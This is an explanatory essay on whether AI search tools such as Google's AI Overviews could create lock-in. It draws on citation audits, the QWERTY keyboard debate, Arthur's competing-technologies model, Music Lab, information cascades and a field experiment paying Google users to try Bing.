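# Path dependence and lock-in from AI systems for search and summarisation

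## What it would mean for an AI information system to be locked in

In AI search, a system retrieves documents and a language model (a program that generates text after training on a very large amount of it) writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Older search engines pointed people to pages to read for themselves. The most widely seen form of AI search is Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written paragraphs above the links on many Google results pages. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put the number of people who see them at 2.5 billion a month. Chatbots such as ChatGPT also search the web and reply in prose, and *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, counts both as generative AI search.

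A tool that reaches so many people may turn out to be mediocre. If it won its audience early, when the alternatives were worse, it might keep that audience even after better systems exist, whereas people normally move to a better tool once someone builds one. It might also go on influencing what people believe after its operators have corrected its mistakes. To judge whether either is likely, it helps to know how AI search turns a question into an answer.

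### From question to answer

Suppose a child bumps their head and a parent asks Google whether to call a doctor. Google did much of the work of answering before the parent typed anything. Its crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page, had copied a large part of the public web into an index, a database that Google can search in a fraction of a second.

Next, the system retrieves pages. Google's guide for website owners describes a technique called query fan-out, in which the model generates related queries and runs them alongside the original. For the parent, these might include "signs of concussion in toddlers". Ranking systems then order the candidate pages by relevance and quality. The ranking behind an AI answer can differ from the one behind the ordinary list of links. Google's Gemini models, for example, can draw on web results from a Google tool called FastSearch. According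 to a US court quoted in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, FastSearch is faster than ordinary Search because it fetches fewer documents, but its results are of lower quality.

The system then gives the language model the retrieved passages and the parent's question, and the model writes a summary. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model also draws on the large amount of information about head injuries that it learned in training. Finally, the system adds citations, shown as links beside the text.

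Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes overviews as designed to show only information that high-quality web results support. Independent audits have found weaker support. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries and split the overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims, and nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear among the first-page results for the same query. Agnoli and colleagues, who sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, estimated that a cited page supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. The two studies checked claims differently, and the health questions were much longer and harder than typical searches, which makes the gap between their figures less surprising.

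Another result from the health audit matters more for lock-in. When Agnoli and colleagues scored the overviews against criteria written by physicians, overviews whose statements matched their citations were no more accurate than the rest, and overviews with no citations did about as well as those with them. One explanation they offer is that the model writes its answer first and the system looks for suitable links afterwards. They could not test this against alternatives, such as that the model may simply be relying on its stored information. If something like this explanation is true, correcting a web page will not necessarily correct the answer that cites it.

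### How users' behaviour returns to the system

People's use of AI search also changes it in two ways, one of which is through clicks and ratings. Google records which links people click and how long they hover over them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* recounts a ruling in which the court called such data "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage" and ordered Google to share some of it with competitors. The data also affect the AI summaries. FastSearch uses signals from a ranking technology called RankEmbed, and Search Engine Journal reports that one RankEmbed model learns from users' clicks and queries and is further tuned by human quality raters. Earlier users' clicks therefore help determine which pages Gemini receives when another parent asks about a bumped head. Google also invites people to rate the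 overviews and uses the feedback to improve them.

More use brings an AI information system more data, which can improve its answers. This is mostly good for users. It is also a case of increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it, and a rival with fewer users has less data to learn from. However, clicks are an imperfect signal of quality, because a parent who believes a wrong answer and closes the page leaves much the same record as one who reads a right answer.

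The other route is slower and runs through the text that people write. Google tells website owners that its generative search models use publicly accessible, crawlable content to learn patterns. If the parent repeats an overview's advice on a parenting forum, a later search may retrieve the post from the index, and developers may train a later model on it. The advice then looks like independent human testimony, although it came partly from an AI system. This creates a feedback loop in which the system learns from people whose beliefs or behaviour it has already influenced. The design makes such a loop possible but does not establish how strong it is in practice, and neither audit traced how much of the text on cited pages began as an AI answer.

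### Four things that can be locked in

The bumped head is a real case from the health audit. The overview's instruction that the parent keep the child awake did not appear in any of the pages it cited. If the instruction is also wrong, and a rival service gives the right answer, four separate things might be hard to change: which system people use, how far they trust it, what they believe, and which alternative sources survive.

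First, people's use of a system can be locked in without their beliefs being locked in. A parent may stay with Google for years because it came with the phone, yet scroll past every overview to the local children's hospital's website and follow its advice to let the child sleep. The parent never tries a rival service, but has not adopted a false belief, and still reads the hospital's website.

Trust in AI overviews can be hard to change even when people switch easily between tools. Another parent moves freely between three search tools on the same phone but treats any overview as settling the matter, even after a friend has pointed out a serious mistake in one. This usually does no harm, because the overview is usually right. The parent may have no false beliefs about head injuries but is still too confident in the overviews. Citations can make this overconfidence worse. *The Rise of AI Search*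 (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a large experiment in which reference links raised people's trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect or invented. Trust lock-in is the possibility that wide use and trust reinforce each other across a whole society.

A parent might read the advice once, pass it on to the grandparents and the nursery, and never use AI search again. If Google fixes the overview a week later, the family may still keep children awake after every knock. The belief would then have outlasted both the family's use of the system and any trust in it. This probably wouldn't count as belief lock-in, which requires people to hold a belief so confidently that new contrary evidence no longer changes their minds. Nobody has shown this family any such evidence, and one conversation with a nurse might persuade them. Keeping a child awake after a bump is also old folk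 advice, so its popularity would not by itself prove that an overview had spread it.

Sources are the easiest of the four to overlook, because they can disappear without the user noticing. If an overview answers most questions well enough, fewer people open the hospital's page, and the hospital may stop maintaining it. Something like this has happened to commercial publishers. Xu and colleagues cite the travel blog The Planet D, which shut down after AI Overviews arrived and its traffic fell by 90%. Even if parents later stopped using Google, distrusted every AI summary and knew that the child can sleep, the hospital's page would still be gone.

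These things can reinforce one another. A person who trusts overviews has less reason to open other pages, and a person with fewer pages to open is less likely to discover a mistake. But each link needs its own evidence, because a measure of use such as market share does not measure trust, still less belief.

### What the terms mean

Path dependence means that the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier events. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) traces the concept to the idea that a small initial advantage or a few random shocks could alter the course of history. Suppose that two AI search services are equally good and the first to launch wins nearly all users. The market is path-dependent if the other service would have won had the launch dates been swapped. A market in which one service wins nearly all users is not path-dependent if that service would have won regardless of launch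 order.

Lock-in is a state that is hard to leave even when a better alternative is available. *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) distinguishes three forms of path dependence. In the first and mildest, past events lead to one of several equally good outcomes, and nobody loses. In the second, a choice that was sensible given what anyone knew at the time turns out badly, but reversing it would now do more harm than good. In the third, people could know that a better option exists and could gain by moving to it, even after switching costs, but they still do not move. Only the third form involves an error that people could still correct. People making claims about AI search often start by describing the first form and end up asserting the third.

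Popularity alone, then, is not lock-in. Billions of people may use a system because it is the best one available, and they may leave when it stops being so. Even increasing returns do not settle the matter. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, argues that increasing returns neither imply path dependence nor follow from it. A search engine that improves with every user may still have been so much better than its rivals at the outset that it would have won from any starting point. (The economist Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies shows the opposite case, where early accidents decide the winner.)

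Habit is closer to lock-in because it makes people slow to change. But some habits end as soon as someone changes a default setting, and those habits don't lock a system in.

Reliance, which means using a system's output as a basis for belief or action, is also ordinary and often sensible. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output when checking would have revealed the error. Aral and colleagues summarise two randomised experiments in which search tools built on language models halved the time people needed for a task. Accuracy was similar to traditional search when the model was right, but people over-relied on the tools when it was wrong. That is a real problem, but it could be temporary if people learn from their mistakes or the tools start to flag doubtful claims.

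Agreement can also be mistaken for lock-in. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of claims, views or sources that a population meets or produces. If every parent in a town reads the same paragraph about head injuries, the variety of advice has fallen. Whether that is bad depends on the paragraph's content, and whether it is permanent depends on what happens when the paragraph changes. People can agree because they have all seen good evidence, and still be willing to change their minds.

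### A test for lock-in

Three questions separate lock-in from these weaker conditions, and they apply to keyboards as well as to chatbots:

1. What reinforces the early lead?
2. What does leaving cost?
3. Does the effect persist once its cause is removed?

Reinforcement has to be a mechanism that someone could look for, such as using click data to rank results. "People got used to it" is too vague. The mechanism must also favour whoever is ahead because they are ahead. If a company stays ahead simply by building a better product, reinforcement isn't needed to explain its lead.

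How hard it is to leave depends on what is supposed to be locked in. Changing a search engine may take a minute in a settings menu and a few weeks of mild irritation. Someone who stops trusting summaries has more work to do, because they must open and compare pages for every question that matters. A website owner who withdraws from Google's AI features loses whatever visibility they bring. A false belief may take almost no effort to abandon, but someone who thinks the matter is settled has no reason to look for a correction. If people know about an alternative and could easily switch but stay anyway, the simplest explanation is that they like what they have, not that they are locked in.

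Persistence is the hardest part to establish. If a company pays phone makers every year to make its search engine the default, its market share could stay flat for decades without any lock-in, because the payments continue to support it. Evidence of lock-in would have to come from what happens to that share after the payments stop. Railway gauge is an example of a standard that outlasted the equipment it was chosen for. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, notes that none of the original equipment built for George Stephenson's track gauge in the early nineteenth century remains in use, yet the gauge survives. Railways almost never replace track and rolling stock all at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones.

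Aral and colleagues write that the move from traditional search to AI search "is about path dependence". They argue that once billions of people have grown used to receiving answers, publishers, platforms and policymakers could reorganise around that default. This is a reasonable account of reinforcement, and it suggests why leaving might become difficult, but their data cannot establish whether the change would persist. They ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that AI Overviews had spread from 7 countries to 229, which shows how fast people came to be exposed but not what would happen if the exposure ended. France had no overviews in either year, so it can show how people search without them, rather than how they respond to losing a tool they have come to depend on.

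## The QWERTY keyboard and the economics of lock-in

Economists usually explain lock-in with the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David used it in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) to argue that a market can settle on the wrong product and stay there even when every buyer behaves sensibly. Other economists think he got the history wrong. The dispute is about how to tell a product that people cannot leave from one that they have no good reason to leave, a question that also arises for AI search.

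### How QWERTY won

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its metal typebars swung up to strike the paper from below, where the typist could not see the print. If a bar jammed, each later keystroke hammered the same letter onto the page, and the typist found out only when lifting the carriage. Sholes spent about six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing, and its mechanics made the last changes. One change put the R in the top row, so that a salesman could impress customers by quickly typing TYPE WRITER using only that row.

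At first QWERTY seemed unlikely to succeed. The machine cost $125, and by 1878 the enterprise was close to bankruptcy. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars, so their layouts did not have to prevent jams. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with the Ideal layout, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

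David's explanation starts in the late 1880s with the arrival of touch typing, which typists first learned on Remington's layout. He names three causes of the lock-in that followed.

David's first cause is technical interrelatedness, meaning that a keyboard and a typist's training are worth little unless they match. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY lessons slightly more valuable, and each new QWERTY typist made the machines more valuable to offices. This led to his second cause, economies of scale, meaning that the overall cost of using a layout, including training and hiring, fell as more people adopted it.

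His third cause is that investment in typing skill was nearly irreversible. By the 1890s manufacturers could change the keys on their machines cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so rival makers adapted their machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the new skill to another firm.

David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". The layout has outlasted the problem it solved, since a laptop has no typebars to jam, but that does not settle whether it was the wrong system.

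### Arthur's model of competing technologies

David drew on Brian Arthur's model to explain how small accidents could settle a contest like this one. Arthur gave an early version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and the best-known version in 1989.

Suppose that typists arrive one at a time, and each learns one of two layouts, A or B, for life. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A. The other half, the S-types, prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each picks whichever layout pays more at that moment. A layout pays more if more people have already chosen it, because more offices own matching machines. If n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each layout, the payoffs are:

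| Typist | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type (prefers A) | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type (prefers B) | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The terms beginning with a and b are what each layout is worth to the typist before anyone else has adopted it. The numbers r and s are what each earlier adopter adds. An S-type learns A, against their own taste, when

a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B

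Collecting the terms that depend on popularity gives s·(n_A − n_B) > b_S − a_S, and dividing by s gives

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

An S-type typist, who prefers B, learns A only if A's lead in adopters exceeds the strength of that preference divided by the value of each extra adopter. Suppose that with equal numbers of adopters B is worth $4 a week more to an S-type, and that each earlier adopter of a layout adds 50 cents a week to its value. The threshold is then 4/0.5, or 8. When A leads by six, its popularity offsets only $3 of the $4, so the S-type learns B. At a lead of eight, the two layouts are worth the same. At nine, A is worth 50 cents more and the S-type learns A. R-types would have learned A anyway, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. If R-types prefer A just as strongly, everyone chooses B once B leads by nine.

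Between these two points, all typists follow their own tastes (assuming that indifferent typists do too). Each arrival therefore raises or lowers A's lead by one with equal probability, so the lead follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game. If typists keep arriving, there will eventually be a run of 17 of the same type, which is enough to carry the lead across one of the thresholds from any point between them. Usually the walk ends much sooner, after 81 typists on average. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical restatement, treats the crossing points as absorbing barriers, which a process can reach but never leave.

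At the start, each layout has an even chance of winning. If A happens to get three typists ahead, its chance rises to two thirds. Luck matters much less when more typists prefer one layout. If six in ten prefer A, and everything else stays the same, A wins about 97% of the time. Accidents decide the outcome mainly when the two options appeal to early adopters about equally. Two such options may still differ in how good they would be in the long run, because one might have improved far more with use.

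The result depends on increasing returns. With constant returns, popularity doesn't affect a layout's appeal, so R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. One layout may get ahead by chance, but its lead grows much more slowly than the total number of typists, and each layout's share approaches one half. With diminishing returns, popularity makes an option less attractive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets costlier as the good dam sites run out. If A gets too far ahead, even R-types choose B, and the lead shrinks. In both cases early accidents have no lasting effect on the layouts' shares.

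Under increasing returns, lock-in becomes more expensive to undo as time passes. A subsidy of $1 a week would win the next S-type adopter back to B when A leads by nine adopters, but it would take more than $46 a week when A leads by 100.

Arthur also noted that if the benefits of popularity level off, the two technologies may share the market instead of one becoming locked in. In the example, if popularity could never add more than $3 a week, it could never outweigh a $4 preference, so people who prefer B would always choose it.

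Arthur acknowledged that his model simplifies. Its adopters choose once, cannot wait to see what others do, and do not try to guess which technology will win. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody cuts prices to attract early adopters. Arthur made these simplifications to keep the mathematics tractable and thought that most of them would not change the result. He suspected that expectations would usually make lock-in more likely, because people would adopt whichever technology they expected to win.

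### Was there a better keyboard?

The main rival to QWERTY is a layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s that suggested retraining a group of typists on it would pay for itself within ten days. If that were true, continuing to use QWERTY would be a costly mistake.

The claim that QWERTY locked out a better keyboard probably isn't true. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. *Typing Errors* (1996), their version for general readers in Reason, describes how they searched several libraries for the Navy report before finding a copy with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts based in a farmhouse attic in Vermont.

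In the Navy experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak for 83 hours, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and gained only 28%. But the two groups were measured differently. The Dvorak typists' gain was measured from their first test to their last, while the QWERTY typists' gain was measured from the average of their first four tests to the average of their last four, which counted some of their early progress as part of their starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. Earle Strong, a later keyboard researcher, reported that Dvorak himself, who owned the keyboard's patent, had conducted the experiment.

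Strong ran a more careful test for the US government's General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Two small studies in the 1970s also found little or no benefit from retraining. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours, and typists at Oregon State University had reached at most 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours.

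According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong. They usually allege that he already opposed the new layout and that other researchers could not examine his raw data. Discarding his study would not help the case for Dvorak much, however, because the Navy's figures would still be unreliable. The samples are small enough that Dvorak could have a modest advantage, but they are hard to reconcile with a ten-day payback.

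Strong tested people who already typed on QWERTY, because the government wanted to know whether to retrain its staff. A result against retraining bears on lock-in because it shows that leaving QWERTY is expensive. It doesn't show which layout a typing school should have taught in 1890, when its pupils had nothing to unlearn.

Liebowitz and Margolis found evidence of real competition in that earlier period. Newspapers from 1888 and 1889 report many typing contests besides the famous one that Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer, won on a Remington in 1888, supposedly as the only touch typist in the world. One champion, Thomas Osborne, typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not use QWERTY. A lack of skilled typists on other keyboards therefore does not by itself explain why QWERTY won.

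### When is a bad outcome a failure?

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which help sort out what each side has shown. QWERTY is a first-degree case if its rivals were about equally good. It is a second-degree case if Dvorak is better but nobody could have known this in the 1890s, and retraining now costs more than it gains. The ten-day payback would make it a third-degree case, the only kind that counts as a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this payback implied a return of about 2,200% a year, and they found it hard to believe that every employer with a large typing pool would pass that up.

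Liebowitz and Margolis also have a theoretical objection. In Arthur's example, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B only 4, but B improves faster with use. Everyone picks A, although a large population would eventually have done better with B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B who foresaw this would pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that, with 100 adopters expected, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such inducements and A's owner only 1,450. On this argument, the market can get stuck on A only if somebody knows that B is better but fails to profit from that knowledge.

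The market for home video recorders had increasing returns, because people benefited from owning the same format as their friends and the local rental shop, but an early lead did not lock them in. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for two years. Its rival VHS used a larger cassette that could hold more tape, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football games. VHS went on sale in the US in 1977 and was outselling Betamax by more than two to one by mid-1979. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

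In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000), David replied to his critics that the three degrees classify outcomes by efficiency, whereas path dependence is about the process that produces them. He also thought the third degree was close to a contradiction, because it requires that everyone could gain by leaving, even after paying all the costs of organising the move. Rational people would not stay in such a situation for long, so it's no surprise that examples are rare.

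David used "lock-in" in a weaker sense, to mean a state that people will not leave unless something outside the system changes, because no one gains by moving alone. Everyone might prefer another state, but nobody can arrange for everyone to move together. The cost of arranging it may be high enough to make staying reasonable, even though the earlier path may have created that cost. David compared this to the millennium bug, the fault in old software that stored years as two digits. Repairing the world's existing code made sense by 1999, at a likely cost of some $300 billion, but that doesn't mean the original choice was harmless.

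In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999), David replied to the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched if a better keyboard existed. He called her reasoning circular because she assumed that markets correct their mistakes, then took the absence of a correction as proof that there was no mistake. He also asked why only those who doubt that the market got it right should bear the burden of proof.

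David is right that people's continued use of a product doesn't prove that it is the best, but it doesn't prove that they are stuck with it either. Showing harmful lock-in requires measuring how good the alternative is, and the measurements for keyboards are poor. QWERTY is therefore a good example of a choice that outlasted its cause, but a weak example of a harmful mistake. Computers somewhat strengthen the case against David, because anyone can now change the layout in software for free, and few people do. But they would still have to relearn how to type, so this is not quite a clean test.

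### Music Lab and markets that run more than once

Historians cannot rerun the 1890s to see whether another keyboard would have won, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied a market small enough to rerun. In their Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, 14,341 people visited a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to a song, rate it and then download it free.

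The researchers assigned visitors at random to different versions of the site. In the independent version, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and zero downloads, so any difference between them had to come from who arrived and what they happened to choose. The researchers scattered the songs over a grid in the first experiment and listed them in order of popularity in the second.

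Seeing other people's choices made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which also listed popular songs at the top of the page. The song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

Quality still mattered, which the researchers measured by downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times* that a song among the five best had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five when people could see each other's choices.

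A 2008 follow-up by Salganik and Watts, with 12,207 participants, comes closer to testing persistence. After a market had run for a while, they secretly inverted its rankings, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, and let new visitors continue from there. For most songs the false popularity became real, as people downloaded what they believed others had liked. But the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded less overall, presumably because the chart kept leading them to songs they didn't much like.

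Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the original data in 2012 and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but made little difference to whether they downloaded a song once they had listened to it. This helps to explain why good songs could recover. A few people kept trying them and could judge for themselves. It also suggests that popularity would have more influence in a market where people cannot easily judge what they have sampled.

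### Information cascades

Social influence can mislead a crowd even when everyone reasons perfectly and nobody gains anything from doing what others do. Abhijit Banerjee showed how in a 1992 paper. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch did the same in another paper that year and called the result an informational cascade.

Banerjee's example has two neighbouring restaurants and 100 diners. General opinion very slightly favours restaurant A. Each diner also has a private hint about which is better, and 99 of the 100 hints favour B. The one diner whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner has a hint for B but can infer that the first had a hint for A. The two hints cancel out, so the second diner follows general opinion and also goes to A. The third knows that the second would have gone to A whatever their hint, so the third learns nothing from that choice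 and is in the same position as the second. The same is true of every later diner, and all 100 end up in A, even though their combined information overwhelmingly favours B.

A simplified version of the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows how often this might happen. Two options start out looking equally good. Each person gets a private hint that is right 60% of the time, sees what earlier people chose, and follows their own hint if the evidence is balanced. Early choices reveal the hints behind them. But once A is two choices ahead, the next person will choose A even with a hint for B, because the evidence is two against one. Their choice no longer reveals their hint, so the person after them is no better informed, and everyone from then on chooses A.

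This is another random walk between barriers, but the barriers are only two steps from the start. The crowd settles on the worse option about 31% of the time. If 101 people pooled their hints and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

The same reasoning shows why cascades are fragile. A million people may have chosen A, but their choices contain only as much evidence as two hints. Suppose a public test now favours B and is as informative as one hint. The net evidence for A falls from two hints to one. The next person with a private hint for B then has equal evidence for A and B, and follows the hint. People's choices start to reveal information again, and the crowd may soon switch to B.

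Public information would achieve much less in Arthur's model, because his typists already know how much they would benefit from each layout. Even if they were told that everyone would be better off with B, no single typist would have a reason to learn it while the offices are full of A machines, so they would need some way to switch at the same time.

### Which assumptions fit information tools

AI search tools accept ordinary questions, so someone who moves to a free rival doesn't have to relearn a skill the way a typist changing keyboards would. Retraining was the obstacle that mattered most to David. Chatbots that remember past conversations may make leaving somewhat harder, but not nearly as hard as weeks of retraining would.

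People can also change their minds, whereas the adopters in Arthur's model choose permanently. Someone can put the same question to two chatbots within a minute. Easy switching would not prevent lock-in by itself. Drivers could change sides of the road on any day, but they stay where they are because everyone else does. Lock-in depends on how much a tool gains from each additional user. Two colleagues can use different AI search services without either being worse off, so the need for compatibility is weak. Popularity does bring data, such as the clicks that help Google rank pages. If the improvement from more data levels off, as many such improvements do, then by Arthur's reasoning a rival that some people prefer could survive.

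Because companies own these tools, Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is relevant. They expect ownership to favour the better product, because its owner has more to gain from winning early users. But the owner of the leading product can also spend money to win users, such as by paying phone makers to install it as the default, and it often has far more to spend than a newcomer with a better product.

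Trust resembles a cascade more than a keyboard standard. A parent who sees friends relying on AI Overviews doesn't learn how often the overviews were right. If most people trust a tool because others seem to, a billion users may provide little more evidence than the first few who checked its answers. Published audits could then do a lot of good, but the theory assumes that everyone hears the new information and realises how little evidence lay behind the crowd's choice. Someone who takes a billion users to mean a billion independent checks would need much stronger evidence to change their mind.

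The recovery of the best songs in Music Lab is also less reassuring when applied to information tools, because listeners needed only their own taste to recognise a song they liked. A parent reading about head injuries cannot recognise a wrong answer that way, and may never find out that it was wrong. Better answers therefore have less chance of winning people back, even where changing tools is easy. Economists have measured how easy it is in practice by paying people who use Google to try another search engine.

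## Google Search and why users stay with it

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. The company attributes this to having the best search engine and says competition is "only a click away". The US Department of Justice, which sued Google in 2020, says Google also bought its position by paying phone and browser makers to set it as the default. Market share doesn't show how much each explanation matters, because it includes both people who prefer Google and people who have never thought about it.

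In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment to tell such people apart. They compared Google with its largest rival, Microsoft's Bing. Together the two have 93% of the US desktop search market.

### Paying people to try Bing

In March and April 2024 the researchers recruited desktop users in the United States through Prolific, an online survey panel. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results come from the 1,461 who searched often enough, had one clear main search engine and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google.

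The researchers divided the Google users at random into a control group, which only learned how to change browser bookmarks, and three treatment groups:

- People in the Active Choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then got step-by-step help with setting it.
- People in the Switch Bonus group could earn money, usually $10, by using Bing for two weeks. When the two weeks were up they had to choose a default, with the same help and no further payment.
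- People in the Default Change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. After that the researchers gave them no more instructions.

Only 1.2% of the Google users in the Active Choice group decided to switch. If people stayed with Google because the setting is hard to find, or because they had never got round to changing it, many more should have switched once someone walked them through it.

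The $10 bonus persuaded 58% of Google users to switch, and 33% of those kept Bing when they had to choose again without pay. They faced the same choice as the Active Choice group, but had spent two weeks using Bing. Their ratings of Bing rose by about a third of the gap they had originally seen between it and Google. In an exit survey of people who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both reasons).

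Many people did not care much which search engine they used. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share of searches to 31%. A $10 offer raised it to 64%, but a $25 offer raised it only to 74%, so a sizeable minority cared a lot.

The most surprising result came from the two-day offer, which 81% of the Default Change group accepted. Among those who switched, Bing's share of searches was 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When asked why they had stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort.

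A payment of $10 for two days changed which search engine many people used for at least two months, which is evidence that an effect can outlast its cause. Some of these people had found something they liked, but others just hadn't switched back, though they could have done so in a minute. A comparison with the Switch Bonus group suggests how many. After a month, 40% of searches in the Default Change group were on Bing, against 22% in the Switch Bonus group, whose members had used Bing for longer but had then been made to think about whether they wanted it.

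Inertia also keeps some Bing users from switching to Google. Among people who already used Bing, 14% moved to Google when they had to choose. This figure is rough because the final sample included only 65 Bing users, but it is far higher than the 1.2% of Google users who moved to Bing.

### Why a search engine is an experience good

Economists call a product an experience good if people can judge its quality only by using it. Mattresses are an example, since a shopper needs several nights to compare two of them. Allcott and colleagues argue that regulators should think of search engines as experience goods too.

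Google users thought they already knew what Bing was like. To test how accurate their beliefs were, the researchers had the extension secretly reverse the order of Bing's results for some people in the $10 group, so that the most relevant links on each page appeared at the bottom. People who used the normal version came to think better of Bing's links, while those who used the reversed version came to think only slightly worse of them. Users had therefore expected Bing's normal results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

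This helps to explain why Google spends some $26 billion a year on default positions, even though hardly anyone leaves when offered a choice. The default stops people from finding out what the alternative is like. When they are free to choose, they can still choose Google based on an impression of Bing that they have had no reason to revise. Unlike David's typists, they could switch easily, but they don't expect to gain anything by it.

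However, experience is a better guide to some kinds of quality than to others. Someone who tries Bing for two weeks will learn whether it is fast and whether it finds the shop they wanted, but perhaps not whether its medical information is right. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products that people cannot judge even after using them, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. Many AI answers are probably closer to credence goods, so people who try a rival could discover that it is less clumsy than they thought but still wrongly believe that it is unreliable.

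Even differences in quality that people noticed had little effect on what they used. Reversing Bing's results clearly lowered its ratings but reduced its share of searches by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points, so this is weak evidence that people ignore relevance. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a search engine with somewhat better results would quickly win users from a worse one.

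### A model of who stays

Allcott and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of demand, which let them estimate the effects of policies they could not test. In the model, people may stay with their default because they prefer it, but also for three other reasons, which economists call frictions: changing the setting may take time and effort, people may not be paying attention to the choice, or they may have mistaken beliefs about the quality of the alternative.

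For people who use Chrome, Google's browser, Google is the default and the model gives Bing's share as

Bing's share = (1 − i) × S(b − c)

Here i is the fraction of people who never think about the choice, b is how much Bing seems to be worth compared with Google, and c is the cost of switching. S(b − c) is the fraction of attentive people who would pick Bing. Under this formula, Bing gets no inattentive people and only some of the attentive ones.

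The experiment's groups make it possible to estimate each part. The Active Choice group's choices show how people value Bing before trying it, and the Switch Bonus group's later choices show how they value it afterwards. The payments show how many people are close to indifferent between Google and Bing. The estimate of inattention comes mainly from comparing the Default Change group, whose members had to remember to switch back, with the Switch Bonus group, whose members got a reminder.

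The estimated cost of switching search engines is less than half a cent per two weeks, but 34% of people are persistently inattentive, meaning they never reconsider their default. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use it for two weeks. This falls to $2.99 after they try it.

In the model, a change of only 21 cents raises the share of attentive Chrome users who choose Bing from 2.7% to 18%. The effect is this large because so many people are nearly indifferent.

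Suppose all Chrome users know how good Bing really is, but Google remains the default. Of the 66% who are attentive, 18% choose Bing, so its share is 0.66 × 0.18, or about 12%. If Bing were the default instead, and users' tastes and knowledge stayed the same, it would keep that 12% and gain the 34% who never think about the choice, for a total of 46%.

This is path dependence in use, although nobody in the model chooses Google because other people have. The default affects each person separately, and it would still affect inattentive people if everyone else left.

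### What would change Google's share

The researchers then adjusted their sample to match the US desktop market, where Bing has a share of about 11%, and simulated several changes. The last column of the table gives the estimated gain or loss to users, in dollars per person per year.

| Change | Bing's share | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | – |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | 24.2% | +$5.92 |
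| Choice screen when people install Chrome | 12.4% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 49.9% | −$72.93 |
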